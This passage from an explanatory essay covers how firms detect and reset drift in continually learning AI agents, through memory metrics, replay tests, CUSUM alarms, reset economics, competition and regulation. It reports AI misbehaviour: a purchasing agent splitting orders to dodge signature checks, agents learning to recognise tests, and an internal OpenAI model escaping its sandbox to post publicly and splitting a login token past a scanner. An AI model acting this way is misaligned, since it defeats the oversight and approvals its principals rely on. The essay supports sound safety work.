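To follow an agent over time, Leshin and colleagues add up the scores of successive edits to a skill. This could mislead, because the scores don't reflect the size of an edit. Ten small edits that each score 0.3 add up to 3, while one large edit that produces the same final text might score only 0.3. The tool also needs an earlier version for comparison, so a person has to review new skills by hand. An agent could also keep a file in a location the tool doesn't cover.

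Lam and colleagues propose measuring the whole memory at once. Their measure of drift is

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where M is the agent's current memory, K is the true record that it ought to reflect, E turns each into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. In practice, an unalterable log of what the agent saw and did would stand in for K. They also argue that if each update adds at most ε of error, and the system corrects the memory against the log every N updates, the drift stays around Nε at most, plus whatever error the correction leaves. With ε at 0.001, a memory could drift by 0.6 over 600 updates, but by only about 0.05 if the system corrected it every 50. They offer this as a conceptual proposal and haven't tested it.

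This measure detects distorted facts better than changed values. If a summary turns "late twice during the port strike" into "unreliable", the memory moves away from the log. But a note that the agent split its steel orders, the parts arrived early and nobody complained would match the log, so the measure would hardly register it. To catch a change in values, the firm would also have to compare the memory with its charter.

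### Finding the memory responsible

Neither measure shows whether a note affects what the agent does. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying an agent's work from just before a decision, once with its original memories and once with one memory rewritten to remove any suspected harmful instruction. It records whether the agent's next action changes, whether an attack or a rule violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. It repeats each comparison three times and uses the majority result.

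Replaying everything is far too slow for an agent at work, so the researchers used the replay results to train a small model that predicts them from the task, the history and the memories. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, the model found 48% to 73% of the memories that caused drift, depending on the benchmark and the agent. The best general-purpose model they prompted to do the same job found 33% to 56%.

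Even so, most of the flagged memories may be harmless. In one of the harder tests, about 41 in every 1,000 memories caused drift. The model would find about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 96 others, so only about one in five flagged memories would be a real cause of drift. That is accurate enough to justify rewriting a flagged note, but not wiping six months of notes.

Pan and colleagues tested memories that an attacker had planted, and the gradual effect of many honest notes could be harder to trace. They also acknowledge that changing one memory at a time doesn't capture how memories work together. The purchasing agent, for example, has both a note that recommends splitting orders and a script that does it. If either is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing while the other remains, so the method would not identify either as a cause.

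### Looking inside the model

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can look for drift there. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) build on persona vectors, directions in that activity that correspond to character traits. They recorded the activity of three open models playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average when the model was its usual self. The resulting direction measures how far the model is behaving as the assistant its developers trained.

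In long conversations, models drifted from their usual assistant persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings, and this drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range reduced those replies without making the models less capable. Models stayed close to their usual persona during coding and other well-defined tasks. Purchasing is that sort of task, so the agent could split orders for months and still measure as a calm, methodical assistant. If the pump maker rents a closed model, it couldn't take this measurement anyway.

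The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a related idea for models whose weights keep changing. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features still worked, perhaps before any change showed in the model's behaviour. The tools for this don't exist yet, according to the piece. The check also wouldn't detect drift in the pump maker's agent, because that agent learns through notes and its model's weights haven't changed since January.

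### Why a laboratory can't stand in for six months of work

Simulating months of an agent's work before release may not reveal how it will drift, because an invented memory store lacks the history of a real one. As Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out, that history includes a long series of decisions about which notes to keep. Testers skip those decisions when they write 10,000 plausible notes in an afternoon.

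Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose simulating it properly. An agent would work through many sessions with simulated users who react to what it does. At intervals, the testers would switch off its learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. They would also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts where a working agent is heading. The researchers describe two ways this could fail:

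- Small differences may grow. Two agents that start out almost identical could end up far apart, as weather forecasts do. If a difference doubled every week, knowing the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about three weeks.
- Agents may settle into different habits depending on where they start. Every simulated agent might settle into good ones, while a few working agents meet an unusual run of events and settle into bad ones.

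Nobody knows how common either problem is in AI agents. One pair of diverging agents would show that the first exists, but simulations can't prove that either is absent, even if every run goes well. If one agent in 200 goes wrong, a test of 60 simulated careers would still turn up no failures about three quarters of the time.

It is therefore better to test the deployed agent with its current memories. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test it after every update, but consider this infeasible for agents that learn often and separately for each user. They also suggest letting an agent gather experience only for as long as forecasts are reliable, which amounts to a scheduled reset. Alternatively, the system could pause or roll back learning when the agent becomes hard to predict. This would be an unusual triggered reset, because the agent might not have done anything wrong yet.

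Testing the working agent raises a different problem because the agent may learn to recognise tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a model that learns to associate formal, systematic questions with evaluations and is more careful when it meets them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and more frequent testing gives the model more chances to learn. Passing a test would then be only weak evidence that the agent hasn't drifted, though a failure would still be good evidence of drift. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because an agent that recognises the first one will probably recognise the next.

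Discarding the tested copy stops the agent from learning about tests in this way, though the original model may already be able to recognize them. The pump maker can also check the agent without tests, because the company's accounts show every pair of orders to the same supplier in the same week that together exceed $10,000. The agent can't behave better for this check because it covers the agent's ordinary work.

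### Adding up weak evidence

A single odd pair of orders proves nothing, but a steady trickle of them might. The cumulative-sum test, a standard tool of industrial quality control, is designed for this. Each week the firm calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm if S_t goes above h. Here x_t is the week's evidence of drift, k is an allowance for what a sound agent would produce, and S_t is the running total.

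Say an auditor samples the agent's orders every week and counts missing checks, such as a quote or a signature. A sound agent averages one a week and the firm wants to catch a rise to three, so it sets k halfway between, at 2, and h at 3. Over eight weeks the auditor finds 1, 2, 0, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3 missing checks. The total stays at zero for three weeks, then goes to 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sets off the alarm. No single week was remarkable, since even a sound agent would have a week with three or more missing checks about every three months.

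The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, an agent that starts well could build up a negative total over months of good behaviour, which would hide the first months of bad behaviour.

A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. These averages assume that missing checks occur independently and at a steady rate:

| h | Weeks to notice a rise from one to three a week | Weeks between false alarms for a sound agent |
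|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 43 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 152 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 538 |

In this range, each extra point adds about a week of delay and makes false alarms about three and a half times rarer. The added delay is acceptable if a week of split orders does little harm, but not if the agent can empty a bank account in an afternoon. A smaller rise would take much longer to detect. The firm must set the allowance, k, from the tested checkpoint, not from the agent's recent record. If it kept updating k to match the last few months, slow drift would raise k along with the count, and the alarm might never sound.

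### How much evidence is enough

How the firm should respond to an alarm depends on how common drift is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often working agents drift. Suppose 2% of agents have drifted by the time of a review, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of sound agents.

Out of 1,000 agents, 20 have drifted. The test flags 16 of them, along with 49 of the 980 that have not drifted, so a flagged agent has about a 25% chance (16 in 65) of having drifted. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag about 13 of those 16 drifted agents and 2.5 of the 49 others. An agent flagged by both tests therefore has about an 84% chance of having drifted.

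The second test has to be able to fail for different reasons than the first. If the first alarm came from comparing the two gasket quotes, repeating that comparison will produce the same alarm, and the chance will still be about 25%. An audit of the accounts would be a better second test.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has drifted, *C* the cost of a reset, including the experience it discards, and *H* the harm from leaving a drifted agent in place until the next review. If a reset prevents all of that harm, it is worth doing when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means when

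*p* > *C* / *H*

If a reset removes only half the expected harm, because the habit survives in a script or the job teaches it again, the threshold doubles. It also doubles if the reset costs twice as much. With a reset that costs 40, in any unit of money:

| Harm until the next review | Threshold if the reset removes all the harm | Threshold if it removes half, or costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 80% |
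| 1,000 | 4% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

When the harm is 100, two alarms are needed to justify a reset. When it is 1,000, one is enough. When it is 5,000, the probability of drift that justifies a reset is below 2%, the share of agents that have drifted, so the firm should reset the agent without waiting for an alarm.

In that last case, the firm might still do better to test before deciding. An agent that passes has only a 0.4% chance of having drifted, which is below the threshold for a reset. Resetting every agent costs 40 each. Testing them all and resetting only those that set off the alarm costs about 23 each, with 2.6 for resets and 20 in expected harm from drifted agents that pass. Testing is therefore cheaper if the test costs less than about 17 per agent. But if drifted agents recognise the test often enough that it catches only 40% of them instead of 80%, an agent that passes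 has a 1.3% chance of having drifted, and the firm should reset it anyway. So when the potential harm is very large, the case for resetting agents without an alarm depends heavily on how much the firm trusts its tests.

The loss from a reset grows as an agent gains experience, which raises the probability of drift needed to justify one. If the loss would be 10 after one month, 40 after six months and 80 after a year, and the harm from drift would be 1,000, this threshold rises from 1% to 4% to 8%. The firm would therefore need stronger evidence to reset its oldest agent than its newest, which is awkward because the oldest has had the most time to drift. With a 2% chance of drifting each month and no tests, the chance that the agent has drifted is 2% after one month, 11% after six and 22% after a year. In this example, it is above the threshold at all three points. Giving the next copy checked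 notes would reduce the loss from a reset, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify one.

False alarms are easy to overlook when judging a reset policy. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied agents, observes that a check that rejects every update blocks all harmful ones but also stops the agent from learning. It recommends counting the useful updates that a check rejects. Similarly, a firm that resets its agents at every alarm may report very few incidents without mentioning the 49 sound agents in every 1,000 that lost their experience unnecessarily. The firm could also respond to an alarm with milder measures than a reset, such as stopping the agent from saving new notes and requiring a person to approve large orders, and look for the cause while running the second test.

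### Resets by the calendar

A firm with no useful test for drift has to reset the agent at fixed intervals. With a longer interval, the firm pays for fewer resets but leaves a drifted agent at work for longer. Let *T* be the interval in months, *C* the cost of a reset, λ the chance that drift begins in any month, and *H* now the harm a drifted agent does per month.

The resets cost *C*/*T* a month. In each interval there is roughly a λ*T* chance that drift begins, and on average it begins halfway through, so the harm lasts *T*/2 months. That makes the expected harm λ*T* × *HT*/2 per interval, or λ*HT*/2 per month. The total monthly cost is

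*C*/*T* + λ*HT*/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*C* / λ*H*)

With *C* at 40, λ at 0.02 and *H* at 1,000, the best interval is √(80/20), or two months. The firm then pays 20 a month for resets and expects 20 a month in harm. Resetting every month or every four months would cost a total of 50 a month instead of 40, so the firm doesn't need precise figures to get close to the best schedule. If the harm is four times as great, the firm should reset only twice as often, because the formula takes a square root.

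The formula assumes that drift is equally likely to begin in any month, does the same harm every month from then on, and goes unnoticed until the next reset. It also assumes that the chance of drift in one interval is small and that a reset removes the drift completely. If drift needs months of accumulated notes to begin, for example, a reset just before it becomes likely would provide most of the benefit.

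The assumption that every reset costs the same is also doubtful. It is reasonable if a new copy soon relearns what the old one knew. But a copy that works for only two months may never discover the foundry's quarter-end discount unless someone leaves it a note. Without that note, a cost of 40 per reset may be too low.

Scheduled and triggered resets make up for each other's weaknesses. A triggered reset lets a sound agent keep its experience, but only works for drift that a test can detect. A scheduled reset also removes drift that nobody has noticed, but discards much harmless learning. A firm with a fairly good test can use both and schedule resets less often. If frequent tests catch 80% of drift almost at once and never catch the rest, scheduled resets only have to remove the remaining 20%. This reduces λ to 0.004, and the best interval becomes √(80/4), or about four and a half months.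 That would be long enough for each copy of the purchasing agent to see at least one quarter-end discount.

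## Whether competition allows resets

A reset every four and a half months might be the best schedule for the pump maker if it had no competitors. If a rival never resets its purchasing agent and gets cheaper steel as a result, the pump maker will want to reset less often. The companies that sell agents are under similar pressure if customers choose whichever agent remembers the most.

### Two predictions about the market

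Shulman expects competition to favour short-lived copies that start from their most productive state. He thinks they might do several times as much work per unit of computing on tasks that take less than about an hour. In his scenario, owners keep adding emulations until wages barely cover the cost of the hardware, so even a modest advantage lets one line of copies outbid the others, which can no longer afford to run. If emulations can double the size of an economy every few weeks, a country that bans short-lived copies will soon fall behind one that allows them, and may drop the ban.

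Companies that sell learning agents are betting on experience instead. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, retrains open models on its customers' own work. According to Inc. Russia, its developers compare an ordinary model to a very clever graduate student in a first job, and say that the economy values specialists with 30 years of experience more. On this view, the purchasing agent becomes more valuable every month, and a rival's cleverer agent can't easily replace it. Investors recently valued Trajectory at $300 million, which shows that they take the idea seriously but not that it is right.

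The two predictions rest on different assumptions about how many jobs a lesson is useful for and how cheaply an owner can copy it.

| | Cheap to copy | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in many jobs | One well-trained template can serve everyone, so losing any single copy costs little | Experienced instances are valuable, but rivals' instances can learn the same things |
| Useful in one job | The firm can restart its agent from notes or a snapshot | The experienced instance is hard to replace, and its owner will resist resets |

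Shulman's argument is strongest in the top left. If one copy spends a month learning to buy steel and a thousand later copies start from its snapshot, the learning time averages less than an hour per copy. The bet on experience is safest in the bottom right. The purchasing agent's knowledge of delivery times belongs in the bottom left, and its sense of which sales reps to believe perhaps belongs in the bottom right.

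A firm can always copy the whole agent easily, but the copy will also split orders, so resets depend on whether the firm can copy only the useful lessons. Copying only those lessons is easier for agents that learn through text than for human emulations. But today's agents also gain less from returning to Shulman's peak state. A language model doesn't need sleep, and clearing its context fixes much of what goes wrong in a long session. Competition might therefore favour clearing the context often and keeping the notes, in which case the agent would still split orders.

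Even if Shulman is right about short-lived copies, competition would favour copies of the most productive state rather than the tested one. He expects larger gains from training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. He also warns that if some changes raise output but make insanity or altered values more likely, competition could force everyone to adopt them. A firm under that pressure would save a new template as soon as its agent got faster, even if the agent got faster by avoiding signatures.

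### Memory as a reason to stay

Vendors now sell continuity as a feature. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes an agent that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026. It runs on its own computer in the cloud, watches the user's email and calendar, and keeps working after the user closes the app. The user talks to it in a single ongoing conversation, and it starts with the memory, skills and app connections from the user's existing Claude account.

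Anthropic limits what this agent can do more than what it can remember. It designed the agent to ask permission before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting anything. Some actions, such as trading securities, remain restricted even if the user approves. Controls like these let a vendor keep the memory its customers want and still block some of the damage a drifted agent could do. The permission requests help less if the user gets many each day and approves them without reading them.

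Experience also makes it expensive to change vendors. Suppose a new vendor's agent would cost the pump maker $6,000 in mistakes and delays while it learned the job. The current vendor could charge up to $500 a month more than the new one, and switching still wouldn't save the firm money in the first year. If the firm could give the new agent the old agent's notes, and the notes cut the $6,000 by two thirds, the current vendor could charge only about $170 a month more.

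A vendor that profits from this has two reasons to resist the measures that make learning safer. A full reset erases what its agent has learned about the pump maker, and with it the agent's advantage over a rival's. And if the agent's lessons are stored in plain text, the customer can copy them and leave. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If that tailoring is in the weights, it would be much harder for a customer to take elsewhere than a page of notes, and harder to inspect for bad habits.

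It is unclear how strong this lock-in is in practice. Claude Duet's launch shows that Anthropic expects people to value continuity, but not how many would turn down a better or cheaper agent to keep it. The text memory stores that Anthropic sells to developers are also easy to export, which makes it easier for those customers to switch.

### Pressure from open-weight agents

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will choose to give the public agents whose updates are unbounded and opaque. Their concern is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, could change that choice. It might happen like this:

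1. Continual learning becomes common, and somebody releases an open-weight agent with no limit on its updates.
2. The agent does noticeably better work than agents with bounded and legible updates.
3. Customers switch to it, or ask their vendors to match it.
4. Developers of closed models remove limits that they would otherwise have kept.

The second step is the most doubtful. If text notes are enough for most office work, as Subramani and colleagues find plausible, the limits will make agents only slightly less useful and few customers will leave.

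Open-weight models can already compete with closed ones. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company built this version of its coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models used lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

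This is better evidence of pressure on prices than of an advantage from unlimited learning. Cursor attributes the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new methods, and doesn't say how much of it came from what the model learned in live use. Someone who downloads an agent and retrains it at home may run none of the tests that Cursor runs on Composer.

Trajectory's product is closer to the first step. A customer chooses an open model and connects the platform to its work software, and the platform retrains the model on records of the model's performance. Harvey, a legal AI company, uses it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. The founders say this is safer than unsupervised self-improvement because people keep control of the training. But the model can still move far from its tested state even if a person approves every round of training.

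Vendors could lose business by keeping limits that are worth more than they cost, because customers may not notice all the damage the limits prevent. Suppose an agent without limits would save the pump maker $3,000 a month more than a bounded one, but its drift would do an average of $4,000 of damage a month. The firm would be $1,000 a month better off with the bounded agent, and might choose it if it understood the risk. But the savings show up in the first month's accounts, while the damage may come two years later as a fraud that a required signature would have stopped. If the firm notices only a quarter of the damage, the agent without limits looks $2,000 a month better.

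### Keeping the agent in-house

A developer could instead keep its most freely learning agent for internal use and sell tested snapshots of it. Subramani and colleagues add that the developer might let a few highly trusted partners use the agent itself for difficult research. Each snapshot would directly replace the last, so customers would get the benefits of continual learning with each new release.

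Suppose thorough testing takes two weeks, and the developer starts testing a new snapshot as soon as it releases the previous one. Customers are then using a snapshot that is two to four weeks old, or three weeks on average. A rival that releases an update every five hours has an advantage only if customers notice the difference that three weeks of learning makes.

This arrangement would suit a developer whose agents learn from its own staff better than Cursor. Cursor's Composer learns from customers, and Jackson and colleagues explain that training works best on data from the same version that is being trained. Training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor held every update back for two weeks of tests, its customers would be producing data from an outdated model.

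Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely the in-house arrangement is. It becomes more plausible if open-weight rivals don't force developers to release their best agents, and if regulators tolerate a large gap between what companies use and what they sell. A rule against that gap might lead developers to restrain their internal agents or to release them sooner.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught. Once, it was told to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public GitHub page. Another time, a scanner blocked it from using a login token,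 so it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran. The purchasing agent does much the same with a $14,000 order.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. On July 20, 2026, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since the model's return to use.

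So OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped using a valuable agent for a time despite strong competition. But the agent was internal, so the pause didn't take a product away from paying customers. OpenAI also retrained and monitored the model. It didn't describe a move to short-lived copies, which would have given up the long runs that made the model useful. It emphasised the model's persistence, which a fresh copy would share, and didn't blame the failures on months of accumulated memories.

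The pause couldn't undo everything, either. The results on GitHub included an improvement submitted to a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it.

### Bing Chat's session limits

Microsoft tried frequent resets on a public product, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, soon after launching it in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. The company therefore limited each session to five turns of one question and one reply each, after which the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* adds that Bing had sometimes gone off topic or given rude replies in long chats.

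| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February, first limit | 5 | 50 |
| February, days later | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft had reason to think few people would mind the chat limits. Its data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users complained anyway. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, the company said it intended to bring back longer chats and raised the limits slightly as a first step.

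The company also worked on the cause. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model sometimes couldn't tell its own answers from search results and users' questions, so Microsoft added tags to help it track who had said what. When the company raised the limits in March, an executive quoted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) cited steady progress on quality. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports the June increase, by which time a session could last six times as long as in February.

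Microsoft cited customer demand and better engineering, and didn't mention rival chatbots. The case therefore shows that customers can push a company to loosen resets, but not that competitors did. The engineering matters too, because a company that has fixed part of the problem can loosen the limit with less risk than before. Those users were losing only a few minutes of conversation, and a firm that lost six months of supplier notes would probably complain more.

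### Contracts and liability

Customers don't always want the newest or most experienced agent. The teams that kept older models running because their tests depended on them were already paying for stable behaviour. A contract could require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep a tested version available, or restore a checkpoint on request. But a small pump maker may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and a customer who cares only about prompt delivery won't ask for them. Contracts also do little to protect outsiders, such as a supplier that loses business because of an agent's false notes.

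Liability can make a firm count harm to outsiders. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. On this test, a party is negligent if it skips the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

This again compares the cost of a reset with the expected harm from drift, but the harm now includes losses to other people. Suppose a reset costs 40, the chance of drift is 2%, and drift would cost the firm 1,000 and outsiders another 4,000. If the firm counts only its own loss, it expects drift to cost 20 and doesn't reset. If it also has to pay for the outsiders' loss, the expected cost is 100, and the reset is worth doing.

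The person harmed would still have to prove what went wrong. If a supplier claims that the agent dropped it because of a false note, the best evidence is the agent's memory store, and a reset may have deleted it. Firms that feared lawsuits might even reset more often to delete such evidence. A duty to archive the store before every reset would remove that incentive and preserve the evidence for investigators.

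### Rules for systems that learn after sale

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with learning after sale only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit decisions and education, or AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15(4) requires developers to design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that its biased outputs become inputs to its later work. A recruitment agent that learns from its own past shortlists carries this risk. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. They could comply by filtering what the agent learns, so the article doesn't require resets.

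Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system makes through learning don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them then. A developer could plausibly do this for a bounded update, such as revised delivery times, but would struggle to list in advance everything an agent might learn from six months of email.

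The EU has postponed much of this through the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems covered by Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for those covered by Annex I. These dates apply to Article 15, which is in Section 2. Article 43 is in Section 5, which this change didn't postpone, but its assessments check systems against the postponed requirements, so they will probably matter little until the same dates. The Digital Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the changes, so the wording of paragraph 4 may be out of date.

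Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a vendor sells a learning recruitment agent in November 2027 and the agent rewrites its own scripts for two years, a court might or might not count the result as such a change.

A planned update to one AI system can also cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the rating to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor makes a planned update that improves the ratings for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive ratings unlike those used to validate them, and the ward alarms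 may get worse although nobody has changed the system that sets them. Perhaps no single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed.

General-purpose agents fit these rules badly. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed state to compare a later one with. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. The rules are less clear when an agent takes on such work by itself. For example, a manager at the pump maker might forward job applications to the purchasing agent, which then starts ranking them. CERRE considers the present rule poorly suited to such cases, because nobody decided to use the agent for recruitment.

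In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to regulate medical software that changes over time. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and it already applies, unlike the EU's high-risk requirements. A plan can work well for a risk score that the manufacturer recalibrates on newer patients, but it would be hard to write one for an agent whose changes depend on whatever it happens to learn from its work.

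The FDA's rules cover a general-purpose agent only if its intended use makes it a medical device. Buying gaskets is neither a medical use nor on the EU's high-risk lists, so the pump maker could leave its purchasing agent running for years without breaking any of these rules.
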